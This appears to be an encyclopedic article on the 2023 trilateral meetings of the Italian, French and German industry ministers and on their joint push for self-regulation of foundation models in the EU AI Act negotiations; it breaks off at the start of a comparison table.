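# Adolfo Urso and the Italy-France-Germany ministerial trilateral on industrial policy and AI

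## The three ministers and their first meeting in Berlin, June 2023

The trilateral was a series of meetings between the ministers responsible for industry in the EU's three largest economies: Adolfo Urso of Italy, Bruno Le Maire of France and Robert Habeck of Germany. They met in Berlin in June 2023 on raw materials, in Rome in October 2023 on artificial intelligence, and in Meudon, near Paris, in April 2024 on green and digital technologies. The meetings had no basis in the EU treaties, and the ministers could not make decisions for the EU. They issued joint statements written mostly for the EU institutions in Brussels.

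Industry ministers had a stake in AI rules because the EU was writing the AI Act, a regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Act needed the agreement of the member states' governments. Telecommunications ministers formally handled it in Brussels, but when a government works out its position at home, the economy ministry usually speaks for the companies that will build or buy the technology. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, and population counts when governments vote, so the other negotiators could not easily ignore a position the three shared.

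### Three offices

Urso took office in October 2022 in the government of Giorgia Meloni, which renamed the Ministry of Economic Development the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy. The Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di riordino delle attribuzioni dei Ministeri* (2022), a briefing by the Italian parliament's research staff, lists one new task for the renamed ministry, helping to set the strategy for protecting and promoting Italian-made goods at home and abroad. The ministry kept its older tasks, including promoting the interests of Italian producers before the EU institutions, which closely matches Urso's role in the trilateral. He shared responsibility for AI with Alessio Butti, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office who handled technological innovation because the Meloni government had no minister for it.

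Le Maire had run the French economy ministry since 2017. His title became minister of the economy, finance and "industrial and digital sovereignty" in the new government that the Élysée (2022) announced on 20 May 2022. Industrial sovereignty is the aim of making or securing the technologies and materials Europe depends on without relying on other powers. The junior minister for digital affairs, Jean-Noël Barrot, worked under Le Maire, so one French ministry handled the budget, industry and digital policy.

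Habeck was Germany's vice-chancellor and, from December 2021, its minister for economic affairs and climate action. His ministry, the BMWK, led Germany's work on the AI Act jointly with the justice ministry. The Free Democrats, the smallest party in the governing coalition, held both the justice and digital ministries, so Habeck could not commit Germany to a position on AI by himself.

### Pressures and groundwork

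By the time the three met, European governments had spent more than a year learning how much they relied on other countries for essential supplies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 set off an energy crisis in countries that had bought much of their gas from Russia. China was the obvious next worry, because it supplied about 95% of the EU's rare earths, as Kraemer and Jones (2023) reported for Reuters. The EU needs these metals for electric motors and wind turbines. In August 2022 the United States passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and subsidies for clean energy, many of them conditional on production in North America. European ministers feared that manufacturers would move there to get the subsidies.

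Governments had begun to coordinate in pairs. BMWK's *Franco-German position on an EU critical raw materials act* (2022) went to the European Commission in September 2022, about six months before the Commission proposed such a law. Emmanuel Macron and Mario Draghi had signed the Quirinal Treaty, a cooperation agreement between France and Italy, in Rome in November 2021. The treaty provides for an economic forum between the two countries. According to a cooperation document on the website of the Italian trade agency ICE, the forum's purposes are to exchange information about industrial cooperation and investment and to coordinate on European questions.

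That forum of economy ministries first met in Rome on 3 March 2023, chaired by Urso and Le Maire, and set up working groups on industrial and technological cooperation, according to Nos Alpes' *Trattato del Quirinale due anni dopo* (2023). The two ministers also signed a declaration. In *Una visione condivisa per una strategia industriale dell'UE verso la transizione verde* (2023), Urso and Le Maire asked for looser state-aid rules for strategic sectors, a common European response to the Inflation Reduction Act, and a European sovereignty fund, for which they promised the Commission a joint proposal. On raw materials, they wanted their mining agencies and companies to consider joint investments in mines, refineries and recycling, and backed minimum targets for domestic production by 2030.

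Two passages foreshadow the later argument about AI. In one, the ministers called for stronger European digital sovereignty and proposed a special forum where the two countries would compare national practice and discuss regulatory questions in EU digital law. They did not mention AI, but they had already set out to form a common view on digital rules. In the other, Urso and Le Maire asked that new EU standards, such as the Euro 7 limits on vehicle emissions, not hinder the investment that companies needed to make for the green transition. They accepted the goal but objected to rules that might slow industry's progress towards it, and a request for "innovation-friendly" AI rules follows much the same reasoning.

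Urso was more direct in June. In *Messaggio al Forum della Camera di Commercio Italo Germanica*, a message to a forum of the Italian-German chamber of commerce in Milan, Urso (2023) wrote that industrial policy is now made in Brussels before it is made in the capitals, and that this was a good thing. He wanted a Europe that was "more sovereign" in its strategic interests, back in control of its supply chains and of transfers of sensitive technology, and also more pragmatic, less ideological and quicker to decide. He told his audience, largely German companies with business in Italy, that he would see Habeck again within days. The message, dated 14 June 2023, does not mention the AI Act, on which the European Parliament adopted its position that day.

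### Berlin, 26 June 2023

Habeck hosted the meeting at his ministry. The French programme for the day, the Ministère de l'Économie's *Déplacement de Bruno Le Maire à Berlin et à Weimar* (2023), billed it as the first trilateral meeting on industrial policy and the first of a cycle, with the next to follow in Italy and another in France. The timetable gave the three ministers half an hour together, official photographs included, and then two hours with industry. Ten companies were due to attend:

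- the mining group Imerys and the copper producer Aurubis
- Volkswagen with its battery company PowerCo, and the carmaker Stellantis
- the energy company Enel, the shipbuilder Fincantieri and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics
- the aerospace and defence companies Airbus and Leonardo
- the investor InfraVia

The programme had no trade union, environmental group or research institute on it.

The ministers met to discuss critical raw materials, the metals and minerals such as lithium, cobalt and rare earths that industry needs and few countries supply. In March the Commission had proposed a Critical Raw Materials Act, under which the EU should be able by 2030 to extract at least 10% of the strategic materials it uses each year, process at least 40% and recycle at least 15%. Parliament and governments were still working on the text, and the three ministers wanted to change it. In their joint communiqué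 they agreed to coordinate their proposals and take common positions on amendments, as S&P Global's *France, Germany, Italy agree to strengthen cooperation on critical raw materials supply* (2023) reported. They asked for the negotiations to end quickly and for aluminium to be added to the lists of "strategic" and "critical" materials. They also planned to coordinate in G7 working groups, according to Clean Energy Wire's *France, Italy, Germany launch joint push for securing critical raw materials*.

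Their other main amendment was more technical and would set separate targets for extraction, processing and recycling of each strategic material, according to Marchal's Agence Europe report, *Germany, France and Italy want to move forward together on critical raw*. Roland Lescure, the French industry minister, had explained why a month earlier, calling it "absurd" to set the same target for cobalt, with 80% of reserves in a single African country, as for lithium, which Europe can mine itself. His remark appears in *France, Germany, Italy pledge close cooperation on critical raw materials*, e-mc2.gr's repost of a Euractiv report on the Berlin meeting.

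The ministers created a working group of experts from the three administrations to follow up. It was to gather data on dependence, compare the criteria by which each government supports projects, and help advance strategic projects in mining, processing and recycling. Funding remained national. France was putting in about €500 million and Italy €1 billion. Habeck wanted a similar sum from the German state bank KfW, but Kraemer and Jones reported that his coalition had not agreed to it. Urso asked for a European fund to support mining investment, but the ministers did not launch one in Berlin.

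Enel used the occasion to urge the EU to add polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels, to the strategic list, and asked for faster permits and suitable financing for strategic projects. Roberto Cingolani, the head of Leonardo, was pleased that the most industrialised countries were joining forces to offer the EU institutions "a comprehensive vision". Urso thought it important that cooperation rested on the key players in industry from the outset.

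Urso also made the largest claim of the day, calling the meeting "the opening of a new phase" in the release that BMWK published and speaking of shaping a European industrial policy for the green and digital transition. The claim had some basis, as Le Maire said that the three countries had never before decided together to strengthen their independence in critical materials, and they did commit to further meetings. But a working group, a set of shared amendments and three separate national funding commitments make a thin industrial policy, and the format was most of what was new in Berlin.

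The Critical Raw Materials Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists aluminium as a strategic material. It keeps a single extraction target for strategic materials as a group, without the separate targets the three ministers had wanted. The aluminium listing is weak evidence of the trilateral's influence, since the French aluminium industry and government had been pushing for it before the Berlin meeting. Still, the format may have been worthwhile because it let the ministers try out a way of working in which the three governments agree on a position, hear from their large companies, and then take that position to Brussels together while a law can still be changed. Le Maire added that other member states could join, so the three could present themselves as a vanguard rather than a closed club.

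The ministers applied the same method to AI in Rome, but there is no sign that they had planned to in June. On 13 July Urso told the Italian Senate that the next meeting would be in Rome on 30 October, and ANSA's *Italy, France, Germany in Rome to discuss about raw materials* (2023) still gave raw materials as the meeting's subject.

### The AI Act in mid-2023

What the three ministers could hope to change on AI depended on how the EU makes laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where the national governments sit, each work out their own version. Both must then approve the same text, which they usually agree on in a trilogue, a closed-door negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. The government that holds the Council's six-month presidency speaks for the whole Council in the trilogue. Spain took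 over the presidency on 1 July 2023.

To pass most laws, the Council needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a law. Germany, France and Italy together represent well over 35%, so they need only one more government to do this. This gives them a good deal of influence before a vote, and a Council presidency that wants a deal has reason to find out early what they will accept.

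Governments often share such views through a non-paper, an informal document that lets them test ideas among negotiators without formally committing themselves. The Berlin communiqué was a public text for the press. On AI, the three governments would issue a public statement in October and circulate a non-paper in November.

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI uses into four levels of risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. For high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, it required risk management, good data, documentation and human oversight before a product could go on the market. For chatbots and a few other systems, it required only that people be told they were dealing with a machine. It added no new duties for other uses.

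This scheme works for a program that does one job but fits foundation models badly. These are large AI models, trained on broad data, that their developers or others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known example is the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The same model can help write a birthday card or screen job applications, so nobody can judge its level of risk from its purpose. The Commission's draft had no rules for such models.

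The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. The governments wanted some of the high-risk duties to apply to general-purpose AI systems, meaning products that can serve many uses. But they left the Commission to decide how those duties would apply, after a consultation and an impact study.

Parliament went much further in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models, however the models were later used. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data, involve independent experts in testing, and enter their models in an EU database. Developers of text- or image-generating models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material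 used in training.

The trilogue opened the same evening. By the end of September the negotiators had still not settled whether the law should regulate foundation models or only the products built on them, and the three governments took up this question in the autumn. Their position was more awkward than it had been on the raw materials law, when they had spoken up in Berlin four days before the Council fixed its mandate. All three governments had agreed to the Council's AI mandate in December 2022, and the presidency was already negotiating with Parliament on that basis.

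## The Rome meeting of 30 October 2023 and its statement on AI

The three ministers met again on Monday 30 October 2023 at Palazzo Piacentini, the seat of Urso's ministry in Rome. This time they discussed the digital transition and artificial intelligence, according to the Italian video news agency Agenzia Vista (2023). The joint statement covered raw materials in one paragraph near the end. Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany* reports that, after their own talks, the ministers met industry representatives from the three countries.

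The Rome meeting fell in a busy week for AI policy, according to a round-up by European Newsroom, a joint service of European news agencies. On the same Monday, the G7 countries, which include Italy, France and Germany, agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the US government. On Wednesday, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. These initiatives mostly addressed the dangers of AI, while the ministers in Rome were mainly concerned with whether Europe would have an AI industry of its own.

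### What the ministers asked for

The ministers issued a joint press release, the Rome statement, whose English text appears in the Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*. They pledged no money, set no deadlines and created no AI counterpart to the raw materials working group from the Berlin meeting. Most of their requests are only intentions. The two with some substance, on a research consortium and on cloud services, concern projects already under way at EU level.

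The ministers' broadest request was that the EU put AI at the core of its industrial policy (the subsidies, research funding and rules governments use to try to build up particular industries). They wanted to help both the companies that develop AI and those that use it. They did not say which EU programmes should shift towards AI, or what should get less support as a result.

The ministers also agreed that multi-country projects needed simpler procedures. When several governments subsidise companies in a shared field, such as batteries or chips, each has to arrange its own support, and the Commission has to check that the subsidies do not distort competition. A large manufacturer has staff to handle this, but a start-up can run out of money while it waits. The ministers hoped that less paperwork would let start-ups join "eventual future projects", which were still hypothetical.

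To help start-ups, the ministers also supported "a strong European venture capital ecosystem", but they proposed no fund, tax change or pension reform that might create one. Venture capital is money invested in young, risky companies in return for a share of ownership. Training large AI models costs a lot long before it earns anything, and a European company that cannot raise enough at home will look for American investors or move.

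The request on research networks was more definite. The ministers wanted to make fuller use of the European Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres where small companies can try out a technology before paying for it, and of similar national competence centres. They also backed a consortium for language technologies and foundation models. It was to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that, according to the European Commission, lets member states pool funding and other resources for digital projects. The members would give developers easier access to computing power, data, skilled people and testing facilities. This would help because few European companies can afford the computers needed to train a large model, and text in the smaller European languages is scarce. The consortium was set up in February 2024 under French coordination. Italy joined, but the European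 Commission (2025) still listed Germany only as "interested" the following year.

### Cloud services and foreign law

The ministers' most contentious request concerned cloud services more than AI models. Cloud providers store data and run software for their customers, and the largest in Europe are American. US law can require them to hand over data even when it is stored in Milan or Frankfurt. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was drafting a certification scheme for cloud services with several levels of assurance, and governments disagreed over whether the highest level should require immunity from foreign law.

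The draft that leaked in the spring of 2023 would have limited that level to companies with their registered office and global headquarters in a member state, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Oceans Apart* (2023). The idea came from France. In July 2021, France, joined by Germany, Italy and Spain, proposed requiring immunity from foreign law and data storage inside the EU, but Germany then reserved its position, according to the same paper. When ENISA's working group discussed the new draft in May 2023, the Netherlands led the opposition and Germany stayed silent, which observers described as ambiguous.

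In Rome, Habeck endorsed a call to protect the most sensitive data "against extraterritorial legislations", a cautious step towards the French position. The ministers committed to that aim but not to the headquarters rule, and they had only "exchanged" views on the certification scheme. A government could pursue the same aim in other ways, for instance by requiring that customers in Europe hold the encryption keys.

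Bauer and Lamprecht objected in *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements* that the headquarters rule in the August 2023 draft would by design shut non-European providers out of the highest certification level. Certification was voluntary under EU law, but member states could require it of public bodies and certain companies, which could then no longer choose an American provider. Excluding American providers may well have been part of the rule's appeal to Le Maire, whose title included digital sovereignty.

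### An "innovation-friendly" AI Act

On the AI Act, the ministers welcomed the progress of the negotiations and restated their commitment to an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach" without unnecessary burdens on companies. The commitment to a risk-based approach was not new, because the Commission, the Council and Parliament had all based their versions of the act on risk. An "innovation-friendly" approach could have involved substantial changes, but the ministers did not name any duty they wanted to remove or soften. They could be specific when they agreed, as in Berlin, where they had asked for aluminium to be put on a list and for separate targets for each material.

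The joint text mentions foundation models only once, as something for the consortium to help develop. The ministers took no joint position on whether the law should regulate them, although this was one of the main open questions in the trilogue, most likely because the governments were still negotiating with one another. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) did not report their agreement on a joint paper calling for self-commitment alone on foundation models until 20 November.

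Habeck went further in his quotation in the press release. He wanted innovation-friendly rules that also covered "general purpose AI", and thought that rules should apply "where specific risks arise in application". If a bank used a language model to decide who gets a loan, for example, the duties under his approach would attach to the loan system, where the risk of unfair treatment arises, and not to the underlying model. Parliament wanted duties on the model's developer as well. Habeck's remarks suggested the direction the joint paper would take.

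### Three ministers at one press conference

Habeck's remarks to the press were more about the speed of regulation than its content. If Europe needed three and a half years to decide, he warned, "we will end up regulating a market that no longer exists", according to Meta.mk, a North Macedonian news site citing the German agency dpa. This is a better argument for finishing the AI Act quickly than for weakening it, and it may also be a reason not to write detailed technical duties into a law that takes years to change. He was upbeat about European companies, some of which he considered better than the American technology giants in many areas, but saw European aversion to risk as part of the problem. Europe had both the capital and the capable companies, he thought, but the two were often not brought together.

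In the press release, Le Maire wrote of common projects and further investment "while ensuring that the risks are mitigated" through the AI Act. At the press conference, he put innovation and financing before regulation and added that "it is innovation that makes regulation", presumably meaning that whoever leads in a technology gets to shape its rules. The two statements are compatible, but the order of his priorities was much clearer at the press conference.

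Urso, as host, spoke mostly about the format and Italy's plans for it. He presented the meeting as a message to the EU from three governments with "a shared vision", called the format a winning formula, and wanted AI policy made "hand-in-hand with industry". He promised to take the same subjects to the G7, whose presidency Italy would hold in 2024, and said his government was working on national provisions. He did not say which parts of the AI supply chain the rules should apply to.

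All three asked for investment by their countries' state development banks. That would have been the most practical financial idea of the day, but the joint statement did not include it.

### Le Maire's investment figures

To show how far behind Europe was, Le Maire told reporters that the United States had invested €50 billion in AI the year before, China €10 billion and the EU €5 billion. He did not explain what the figures included. The Peninsula published them in an AFP report, *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023).

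The closest published match is Stanford HAI's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), which covers private investment in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. In 2022 this investment was $47.4 billion in the United States, $13.4 billion in China, and $11.0 billion in the EU and the United Kingdom together. Subtracting the United Kingdom's $4.4 billion leaves about $6.7 billion for the EU, or a little over €6 billion. Le Maire was therefore roughly right, but he rounded in his own favour, since on these numbers the United States invested about seven times as much as the EU, not ten. Germany accounted for $2.35 billion and France for $1.77 billion. Italy was not among the top fifteen countries, of which Finland ranked last with $0.61 billion.

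The Stanford figures are also less precise than they look. The largest Chinese deal of 2022 was $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, which makes electric cars. Celonis, a German business-data firm, accounted for $1.2 billion of the European total. The figures exclude what Google and Microsoft spent on their own research.

The gap is now much wider than Le Maire described. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, $20.9 billion in Europe and $12.4 billion in China. France had $4.4 billion and Germany $3.9 billion. The European figure includes countries outside the EU, but the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports the EU separately and shows a similar pattern for venture capital alone.

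| Source and year | United States | EU or Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Maire, for 2022 | €50bn | €5bn (EU) | €10bn |
| Stanford HAI, private investment, 2022 | $47.4bn | about $6.7bn (EU) | $13.4bn |
| Stanford HAI, private investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $20.9bn (Europe) | $12.4bn |
| OECD, venture capital, 2025 | $194bn | $15.8bn (EU) | $13.9bn |

The United States now leads Europe more than twelvefold on either 2025 measure. The Chinese figures are probably far below total spending because they exclude state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

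The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* estimates AI investment in the EU at €257 billion in 2023, of which €188 billion was private. Its experimental method uses a wider definition of investment that also counts specialists' pay, training, equipment and companies' own research, and the total is about fifty times Le Maire's figure for the year before. The gap with the United States remains, however. For AI research and development alone, the same method gives about €90 billion for the United States and roughly €10 billion for Germany.

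More money doesn't always produce better models, either. Europe attracted more private investment than China in 2025, yet American and Chinese models have traded first place in performance rankings since early that year. In March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7% (Stanford HAI, *Inside the AI Index*, 2026). Chinese state funding explains some of this, but probably not all. Le Maire was right that Europe had too little investment, but that may not have been its only shortage.

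### Competitiveness first, and what it leaves out

The word "risk" appears four times in the Rome statement: three times in quotations from Habeck and Le Maire, and once in the joint text, in the phrase "risk-based". The dangers described in the joint text are to Europe's position, from red tape that holds back innovation and foreign laws that reach European data. The text does not describe any harm that an AI system might do to a person. It does not mention discrimination or severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

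The ministers almost certainly knew of such risks. In the G7 (2023) statement of the same day, the leaders of their countries and four others singled out foundation models and generative AI, and acknowledged the need to control risks and protect people, society and democratic values. The Council of the EU had also already asked member states to approve the Bletchley communiqué on the EU's behalf, in a notice dated 27 October, *Schriftliches Verfahren zur Billigung der Verhandlungen und des Kommuniqués des Gipfels* (2023). The Bletchley Declaration particularly emphasised cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, according to Agence Europe's *EU and some twenty countries adopt Bletchley Declaration* (2023).

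Besides addressing funding and cloud services, the ministers wanted to influence the AI Act, in which the EU was deciding what obligations the developers of these models would have to the public. Economy ministers could reasonably have left safety to others if they had kept to the first two subjects, but not while trying to influence that law.

Starting from competitiveness is reasonable. If Europe buys all its AI abroad, it depends on foreign companies for price and access, and its regulators have fewer people nearby who understand the technology. Paperwork also burdens small companies more than large ones. Three weeks before the Rome meeting, Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, had urged France and Germany to secure the best competitive conditions for AI developers in the trilogue and warned against stifling AI with rigid rules.

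But the investment gap is poor evidence that AI rules caused it. Le Maire's figures were for 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft with no legal force. Habeck blamed investors' caution, which has little to do with AI regulation.

Not all business groups wanted light rules for AI models. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, argued that the G7's voluntary code should not replace transparency duties, that these duties had to cover foundation models too, and that companies needed reliable, binding rules to compete on equal terms. This position makes sense because most of DIHK's members will use AI models rather than train them. A machine-tool maker that builds a product on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or repeat the safety tests. If the law puts duties only on the application, lighter rules for large developers can mean heavier ones for the small firms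 that the ministers said they wanted to help, because those firms have to answer for systems they cannot examine.

Habeck's principle that rules belong where risks arise in application has a more serious difficulty. It works well for loans and job applications, but badly when the danger comes from what the model can do, whoever uses it. If a model can guide a user through an attack on a hospital's computers, there may be no bank or employer to regulate, only the attacker and the developer, and the developer is the one who can test for that ability before release. Competitiveness is a good argument for the ministers' requests on financing and computing power, but it does little to address this problem.

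### Urso at Bletchley Park

Two days after the Rome meeting, Urso was at Bletchley Park. Decode39's *AI, innovation and industry. Urso in London (waiting for Meloni)* reported that he was due to attend sessions on the misuse of AI models and how policymakers could respond. He took a different tone from the one in Rome, telling the summit that governing AI called for binding rules on complex systems, with a proper analysis of risks beforehand and clear responsibilities for those involved. Business24, an Italian news channel, quotes him praising Biden's order and the British decision to create an AI safety institute. He said complex systems had already shown abilities that surprised their developers, and he worried that a few private organisations could end up with too much power.

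Urso himself linked the Rome meeting to the Bletchley summit. He said that, after the agreement between Italy, Germany and France, Bletchley was the start of involving other continents in "a new global alliance, as for the climate", on rules and protections for AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, also drew on climate policy in her speech at the summit, which Giurcost carries in Italian translation. Her model was the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments but leaves them free to decide whether to act. Urso's idea was more ambitious, because an alliance on rules would require governments to agree on what developers must do.

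The speech can be reconciled with the Rome statement, since a law can be both binding and light on paperwork, and Urso cited EU legislation as an example of what he wanted. But prior risk analysis for complex systems, some with abilities nobody expected, is close to what Parliament was asking of foundation model developers. Less than three weeks later, Urso's government joined France and Germany in opposing binding rules of that kind.

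## The joint paper on foundation models and what the AI Act kept of it

When the three ministers met in Rome, the negotiators in Brussels seemed close to agreeing how to regulate foundation models. At the trilogue of 24 October 2023, Parliament had dropped its plan to apply the same rules to every such model. The talks had moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter duties for developers of the most powerful models than for the rest. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that the developers facing stricter duties were mostly non-European companies.

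The Spanish presidency wrote this approach into a draft on 5 November. Every developer would have to document a model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to submit to audits, register their models in an EU database and assess systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The negotiators still disagreed on how to tell which models were the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to decide within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

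### The breakdown in November

Within days, France, Germany and Italy opposed any legal duties on foundation models. They did so in the Council's telecommunications working party, where national officials prepare their governments' positions. According to Euractiv (2023), France led the opposition and won German and Italian support. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* describes only France and Germany as leaders of the opposition.

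Parliament's representatives broke off a meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that when he left the room on Friday 10 November, he would have given the law a 0% or 10% chance. By the following Wednesday, he thought the chance of finishing before the 2024 European elections was about 50%.

Taylor Wessing called the three governments' move a U-turn, which is only partly fair. The Council's December 2022 mandate also contained no duties for the models underlying general-purpose AI systems. But about a month before the last trilogue of the year, the three governments abandoned the compromise that the presidency had been negotiating on their behalf.

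Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The short joint non-paper was titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*.

### What the three governments proposed

The governments held that the law should deal with uses of AI and "not the technology as such". They therefore wanted its rules to cover general-purpose AI systems but not the models underlying them. The law would apply to ChatGPT, for example, but not to GPT-4, the model on which OpenAI built it.

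For the models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow the principles that the G7 had just agreed and Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which encouraged companies to adopt voluntary codes for uses that were not high-risk. Every developer would have to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available. The card would explain how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. As examples of its contents the governments listed:

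- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the intended use and potential limitations
- the results of studies on bias
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses

The same scheme would apply to all models, because the governments opposed "a two-tier approach". A new governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public.

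The governments would impose no sanctions at first. They would consider them only after an observation period of unspecified length, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the code and failed to correct breaches that others reported. A sanction system "could" then follow, after an analysis of the failures and an assessment of the system's impact. It would cover only breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer that honestly described its poor security would not have been sanctioned for it.

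The term "mandatory self-regulation" is close to a contradiction. The governments tried to resolve it by making the card compulsory and leaving its contents to "best practices within the developers community", but they did not explain what would compel a developer to publish one. The G7 code and Article 69 were both voluntary, and without sanctions a developer that published an empty card, or none, risked only bad publicity. The Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* describes the commitments as voluntary but binding on companies that sign up. That is at least coherent, since contracts work the same way, but weaker than a duty that applies to every model.

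The governments rejected a second tier even though its stricter duties would have fallen mainly on the American competitors of European developers. According to Reuters, their reason was that customers might trust the smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the large ones. This argument is not in the joint paper, so it presumably came from officials. A simpler explanation is that the European companies hoped to build models powerful enough for the upper tier themselves.

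### From the Rome statement to the joint paper

In the joint paper, the governments "reiterate" their commitment to an innovation-friendly and risk-based AI Act with fewer unnecessary burdens on companies. The ministers had used almost the same words in Rome nineteen days earlier. The joint paper does not mention the Rome meeting, but the governments had probably read the statement from it.

| Subject | Rome statement, 30 October | Joint paper, 18 November |
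|---|---|---|
| Aim of the AI Act | Innovation-friendly, risk-based, no unnecessary burdens | The same, plus open and competitive digital markets |
| Source of risk | In Habeck's quotation only: application | All three governments: application, not the technology |
| General-purpose AI | In Habeck's quotation only: the rules should cover it | Rules for systems, codes of conduct for models |
| Foundation models | A subject for a research consortium | Model cards for all, no second tier |
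| Enforcement | Nothing | A governance body, with sanctions possible later |
| Money, computing power, cloud services | Several requests | Nothing |

Habeck's view thus became the common position of three governments, but all the details of how the scheme would work were new. The overlap is good evidence that the Rome statement and the joint paper came out of the same discussions. It does not show that the trilateral produced the paper, which names three countries but no minister or ministry.

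Most of those who defended the joint paper in public were German. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters that he was very pleased with the agreement, and that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology to play in "the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Habeck's ministry, said it balanced using the opportunities of AI with limiting its risks, in a field that nobody had yet defined. The Reuters report, reprinted by Inquirer Technology as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), quotes both of them but nobody from France or Italy.

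*Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* (Briganti, 2023) reports that Emmanuel Macron had recently called for regulation that was "not punitive". The French position therefore had his support. Urso's view of the joint paper is unknown, and the Italian contribution could have come from his office or that of Alessio Butti, with whom he shared responsibility for AI.

### The critics and the governments' case

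An anonymous official in Parliament told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law, told ANSA that the proposal gave companies no incentive to respect rules they had set for themselves, and that the most powerful models needed clear obligations backed by sanctions. He cited OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before the paper circulated and took him back within days. Benifei thought such an unstable company should not be the only one checking a model with systemic risks.

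Jascha Bareis made a similar charge in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), arguing that the scheme amounted to lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. This overstates the case, because the governments did propose a body that could check the model cards, and they left open the possibility of sanctions. But the body would have read what developers wrote about their models, and the proposal did not say it could test the models itself. Bareis also expected the costs of compliance and liability to fall on the small firms and public agencies that use the models. The governments proposed to address this through model cards, which would pass the necessary information down the chain. A card would help a small firm choose a model, but the firm would still have to trust the developer for most of the information in it.

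Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had spread for years to avoid accountability. Her statement, in ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), cites harm from AI in mass surveillance, policing, welfare and border control. These are all applications of AI, which the three governments were willing to regulate, so the examples are weak evidence against the joint paper. Her worry about delay was a stronger objection, because the protections against those uses would have been lost if the dispute had stopped the whole law from passing.

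Many critics blamed two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, for the governments' reversal. Taylor Wessing attributed it to pressure from the countries' AI companies, and Verfassungsblog named the same two. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that Cédric O, a former French digital minister then working with Mistral, had warned that the AI Act could kill the company. The companies argued that strict rules would stop them from catching up with American and Chinese competitors, and that a tier for foundation models was a "regulation within regulation" that undermined the Act's risk-based design.

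The governments' reasoning follows this closely, and O's career gave Mistral unusually good access in Paris. The companies probably had influence, but we can't tell from this whether they changed the governments' minds or gave them arguments for what they already believed. Habeck and Le Maire had plenty of their own reasons to want European developers to succeed. The theory also explains Italy's part badly, since neither account names an Italian company.

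The best argument for the joint paper was that nobody in 2023 knew how to reliably test a foundation model for dangerous abilities. "Untested norms" was a fair description of much of what Parliament wanted. If legislators write immature methods into law, companies may spend years meeting requirements that do little for safety, and small companies can least afford this.

The governments' scheme was weak on legal certainty, which they had cited in its favor. Developers would have faced codes that did not yet exist, a governance body with undefined powers, and possible sanctions after a period of unknown length. They could have planned more easily for a short list of duties in the law.

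### The December agreement

The Spanish presidency thanked the three governments for their contribution and kept looking for a deal. It had little choice. Table.Media reported on 21 November that no qualified majority for legal rules on foundation models was in sight without the three governments, and Parliament would not accept a law without such rules.

The Commission had proposed a compromise text on 19 November, one day after the joint paper. It distinguished general-purpose AI models from general-purpose AI systems and required model cards, much as the governments had suggested. It also kept the second tier they opposed, with computing power as the initial measure of systemic risk. A day is too short to draft such a text from scratch, so the Commission was probably responding to what the governments had been telling negotiators for weeks.

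The final trilogue began on 6 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early the next morning, but that police use of AI then held them up. They reached a political agreement late on 8 December. In February 2024 all 27 governments approved the text, including Italy, France and Germany, which had tried to keep foundation models out of it.

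| Request in the joint paper | Outcome |
|---|---|
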